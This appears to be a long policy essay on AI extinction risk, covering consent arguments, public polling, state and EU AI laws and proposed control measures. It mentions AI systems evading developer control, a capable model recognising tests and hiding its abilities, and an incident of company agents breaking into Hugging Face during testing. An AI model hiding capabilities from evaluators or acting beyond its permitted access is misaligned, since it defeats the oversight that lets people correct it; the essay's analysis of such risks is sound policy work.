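The limit is still 94% when X is 40 years, but it falls to 49% when X is 1,400 years. A parent who would give up any length of life to save their child has no finite X and should accept no added risk to the child for their own benefit, though they might accept some for the child's benefit. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and want them to live long enough to be cured.

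Comparing averages can also favor a launch that hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under his simplest condition, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 56. In his later models, each further year of a long life counts for less, which lowers the limits on p, but he uses only a mild version of this adjustment.

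In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and by Bostrom's reasoning someone his age has more to gain from an early launch than a child does. The old and the sick have the least time to wait, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait decades for a safer system and still benefit. Averaging across them can't settle whose timetable to follow, or whether anyone may take the risk on behalf of people who have refused it.

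## Whether law and politics should put extinction first

A government that accepts that AI might kill everyone, and that prevention is worth paying for, still has to decide what to do when prevention conflicts with its other aims. People who call preventing extinction a priority can mean any of three things.

### Three meanings of priority

In its mildest sense, "priority" means that extinction is one serious concern among several. The government would fund safety research and test models, much as it prepares for pandemics, and compare each measure with other uses of the money. In a stronger sense, it means that preventing extinction gets attention and money first, and other problems have to wait. It can also mean that nobody may take more than a certain risk of killing everyone, whatever the benefits. Such a limit need not cost the government much. Aviation regulators refuse to license an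 unsafe airliner however profitable it would be, but no country spends most of its budget on aviation.

The cost-benefit argument supports taking extinction seriously, since even cautious assumptions can justify spending billions of dollars on AI safety. But it gives extinction no special status, because governments can use the same method to value safer roads and cancer screening. Once a government has paid for the most effective AI safety measures, the next billion dollars may save more lives elsewhere.

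Whether preventing extinction should come first depends largely on how likely extinction is. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out at about 1% a year. All other causes of death together kill about 0.9% of Americans a year, so if he is right, AI is at least as dangerous to the average American as everything else combined. Putting anything else first would then be hard to justify, provided more attention and money could lower the risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 0.005% a year, less than half an American's annual chance of dying on the road. A risk that small deserves a serious effort, but it should not come first unless future generations are given great weight.

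The case for a limit rests mainly on consent, so someone can support a limit without thinking that extinction is likely or that preventing it should dominate public spending.

The 2023 statement's call for "a global priority" fits the mildest meaning, but some critics heard something stronger.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers from Montreal and Google, argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that calling a problem a "global priority" suggests it is one of society's highest priorities. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and the public can attend to only so many problems. Focusing on rogue superintelligence would therefore, they argued, take attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as mass surveillance and biased decisions. They would still fund some research on extinction.

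They also point out that a rule can reduce one danger and increase another. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make developers less transparent and help a few companies build a monopoly. This is the best part of their case, because the conflict would remain even if governments had unlimited time. A monopoly might make it easier for a few owners of AI to ignore everyone else, which is part of the danger described in step 3.

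They are less convincing when they compare AI to asteroids, on which governments spend relatively little because a strike is unlikely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet this century at about one in a million, yet NASA spent more than $300 million on a mission that knocked an asteroid off course in 2022. The superforecasters' figure for AI is 3,800 times as high as Ord's. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

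Richards and colleagues expect plenty of warning because AI depends on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and each step towards automating these gives people a chance to intervene. This is reassuring about a sudden takeover, but much less so about gradual replacement, in which people would take each step willingly to save money.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people worry less about AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

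One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. In all three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

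The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

The main evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would look statistically significant if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

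These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but they don't show how legislators divide their time. A participant can rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for three hearings has to leave something out. The experiments also measured opinions after one brief exposure, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of news coverage.

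Recent laws suggest that legislators can deal with both catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which requires safeguards for users of companion chatbots. The EU regulates hiring software and the most powerful models in a single act. This fits the argument of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, though nobody can know which other laws these legislators might have written with more time.

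Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) have nearly the opposite worry, that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long. They argue that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But campaigners who talk about those harms instead could win the wrong policy, since a law that protects teenagers from manipulative chatbots would do little to control a superintelligence.

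### Whether the story serves the industry

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published in October 2026 after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations ordinary people can't understand. In his view, calling those creations dangerous makes the men seem even cleverer, and treating progress as inevitable discourages people from asking whether anyone should build such systems. Ball therefore wants critics to challenge how the industry frames the debate as well as its probabilities.

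David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejected a cruder version of this charge before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said it was "demonstrably false" that concern about extinction is a corporate PR stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thinks they are mostly desperate, because they expect to build something within a few years that scares them and want somebody to stop the race.

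Krueger is right about the history, since Turing and Good wrote about machines taking control long before there was an AI industry. But this doesn't answer Ball, who mentions earlier warnings himself and accuses the companies of exploiting an old story.

A better test is whether the companies support rules that would cost them money, and their record on this is mixed. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed.

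In July 2026, however, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help find ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Fortune (2026) explains that any company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want rules that bind everyone. Such rules might also protect the current leaders from newcomers, so the endorsement doesn't show what motivates the companies.

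A selfish motive also would not show that the warning is false. An arms manufacturer profits from warning of an invasion, but the invasion may still be coming. Ball's criticism is most useful as a reason for governments not to let AI companies judge the risk or write the rules themselves.

### Who may take the risk on everyone's behalf

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks whether to jump over a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies, unlike the driver, are risking eight billion lives without asking.

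He does not think the rules for consent in medicine can simply be extended to AI. If everybody had a veto, one person could stop any large project, and most technological progress would have been impossible. But people who cannot opt out have not really consented. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone is "morally impermissible".

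This supports a limit on risk, but the limit can't be zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but he thinks the present risk is well into double digits and far above what he would accept.

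He adds that a limit has to cover all AI systems together. If each new release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

0.98^35 ≈ 49%

Even a one-time 2% risk of extinction is very high by the standards of other industries. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and such an accident would not threaten humanity's survival.

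One objection is that caution also harms people who have not agreed to it. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, some patients who would have accepted the risk will die because a government delayed superintelligence. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, which supports Häggström's case for caution, but utilitarians generally do not accept that distinction.

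It is also unclear whose votes should count. American voters can't consent for a call-centre worker in Manila, and even a worldwide majority would be imposing the risk on a minority and on every child. Häggström's democratic consent is a compromise, like the one societies already accept for dams and power stations. It settles only who should decide, so if well-informed voters chose to accept a 5% risk, his argument from consent would give little reason to overrule them.

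### What people say they want

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll about futures that AI companies present as successes. The firm surveyed just over 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults. The table gives Teslo's summary of the results, not the wording of the questions.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
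| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo infers that the public is being asked to accept a 10% chance of extinction in return for a future it doesn't want. If Teslo is right, Häggström's case is stronger, because the passengers in the taxi don't want to go where the driver is taking them.

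But people may dislike the idea of a world without work because they expect to be poor in it. Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from their answers that Americans want the gains shared broadly and equally.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, criticises an earlier Blue Rose survey. Blue Rose highlighted the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and gave much less prominence to the nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. It also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. These criticisms don't show that the November results are wrong, but opinions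 about imagined futures are probably easier to change than opinions about present life.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published in September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

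Far fewer people think extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, held between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. Coleman and colleagues similarly found that Americans ranked extinction sixth of eight issues.

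Concern has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Large majorities of Americans say AI is developing too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey of adults in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" in an October AP-NORC poll.

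Support for a complete halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the 58% who would press Blue Rose's button might therefore prefer a slower pace if they could choose it. Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 poll in which about two in three adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

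Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them, although many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. But Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can like AI and still be unwilling to accept a risk of extinction, but American polls don't represent everyone who would bear that risk.

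The American results strongly support independent safety standards, but offer little support for making extinction the government's first priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents favoured such standards even if these slowed development.

### What current rules count as catastrophic

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

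- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A single AI attack that killed everyone would easily meet this definition, but so would one that injured 51 people. Gradual replacement would not meet it, because it involves no single incident and every system might do exactly what its owner wanted.

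The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. It does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

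New York's legislators wanted to go further. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

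In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose such risks. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

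A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply and lists four systemic risks they must always assess: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these rules come to a limit, but each company sets its own criteria, so in effect it chooses its own Faust parameter.

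The Act may also have a gap, because some lawyers think its research exemption covers testing inside companies, The Next Web reported in October 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during such a test.

The US federal framework is the hardest to assess. In June 2026 an executive order called for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government has shown it can force a company to withdraw a model, but it has not published the level of risk that would justify doing so. In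 November, The Information reported that the government was refusing to release information about the framework.

The Californian, New York and European rules do not name human extinction as a separate risk or limit how far AI may replace people. An American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, does define an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. But it only requires officials to assess and plan for such risks, and puts no restrictions on AI companies.

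Leaving out the word "extinction" barely weakens the rules about sudden disasters. Regulators need to act on warning signs, and a threshold of 50 casualties lets them do so long before everyone is in danger. The lack of an enforceable limit on risk is a much bigger weakness, because a developer can publish its plan, report its incidents on time and still take a risk that most people would refuse.

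### Which measures address which step

Governments have adopted or considered measures that address different parts of the argument for human replacement. Most of these measures also serve other aims, so people who think extinction is very unlikely may still have reasons to support them.

| Measure | Part of the argument it addresses | Other aims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and incident reports | Loss of control, which could let AI take power or kill | Preventing cyberattacks and weapons development |
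| Limits on superintelligence, or an international slowdown | Step 1, AI that can do everything better | More time for workers and institutions to adapt |
| Human decision-makers in government, courts and armies | Step 2, the transfer of decisions to AI | Accountability and fair treatment |
| Taxes, public funds and basic incomes | Step 3, people who can't support themselves | Less poverty and inequality |

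Testing is inexpensive and can reveal dangerous abilities, but Häggström explains why it can't guarantee safety. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers also have to run a model before they can test it, which exposes their staff and computers to it. Audits and incident reports help with this last problem if they cover what happens inside companies, but they can't show how a model will behave once people can no longer stop it.

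Proposals to limit the capability itself go furthest. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names human extinction as one of the dangers and proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's beneficial applications.

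The usual objection is that the US could not tell whether China was cheating. AI Frontiers proposes that each country send inspectors into the other's AI companies to watch the work, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. They could check, for instance, that AI systems were not designing their successors without supervision. The US and the Soviet Union similarly used inspectors to count each other's warheads. To find secret projects, governments would track advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Krueger also sees chips as a key point of intervention, since nobody can race without large numbers of them.

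Chips would become harder to track as developers learned to do more with fewer. If the number needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors would therefore have to restrict research on efficiency too.

Lack of political will is a more immediate obstacle. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that the world can still stop, or even slow down when agreed warning signs appear. AI Frontiers agrees that the will is missing, but expects that mass unemployment or a serious security crisis could create it quickly. A slowdown would also delay AI's potential medical benefits, so unlike testing, it is justified only by a substantial risk of extinction or a limit like Häggström's.

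None of this would stop a gradual handover to AI systems that were well tested and obedient. Preventing that would require people to keep real authority over important decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, credit and the courts. That can catch unfair decisions, but an official who approves a thousand recommendations a day has little influence over any of them. A stronger rule would reserve some decisions, such as criminal sentences or orders to kill, for people and give them enough time and information to disagree with an AI's advice. Countries would be reluctant to adopt such a rule for their armies unless their rivals did too.

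Sharing income would protect people from destitution, but it would not stop them from losing political power. Owning shares in a public investment fund could protect them somewhat better than receiving a benefit. A parliament can cut a benefit in its next budget, whereas shareholders have a legal claim to the fund's profits and may have a vote on how to run it. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could disregard either arrangement, so citizens would have to secure their political rights before that happened.
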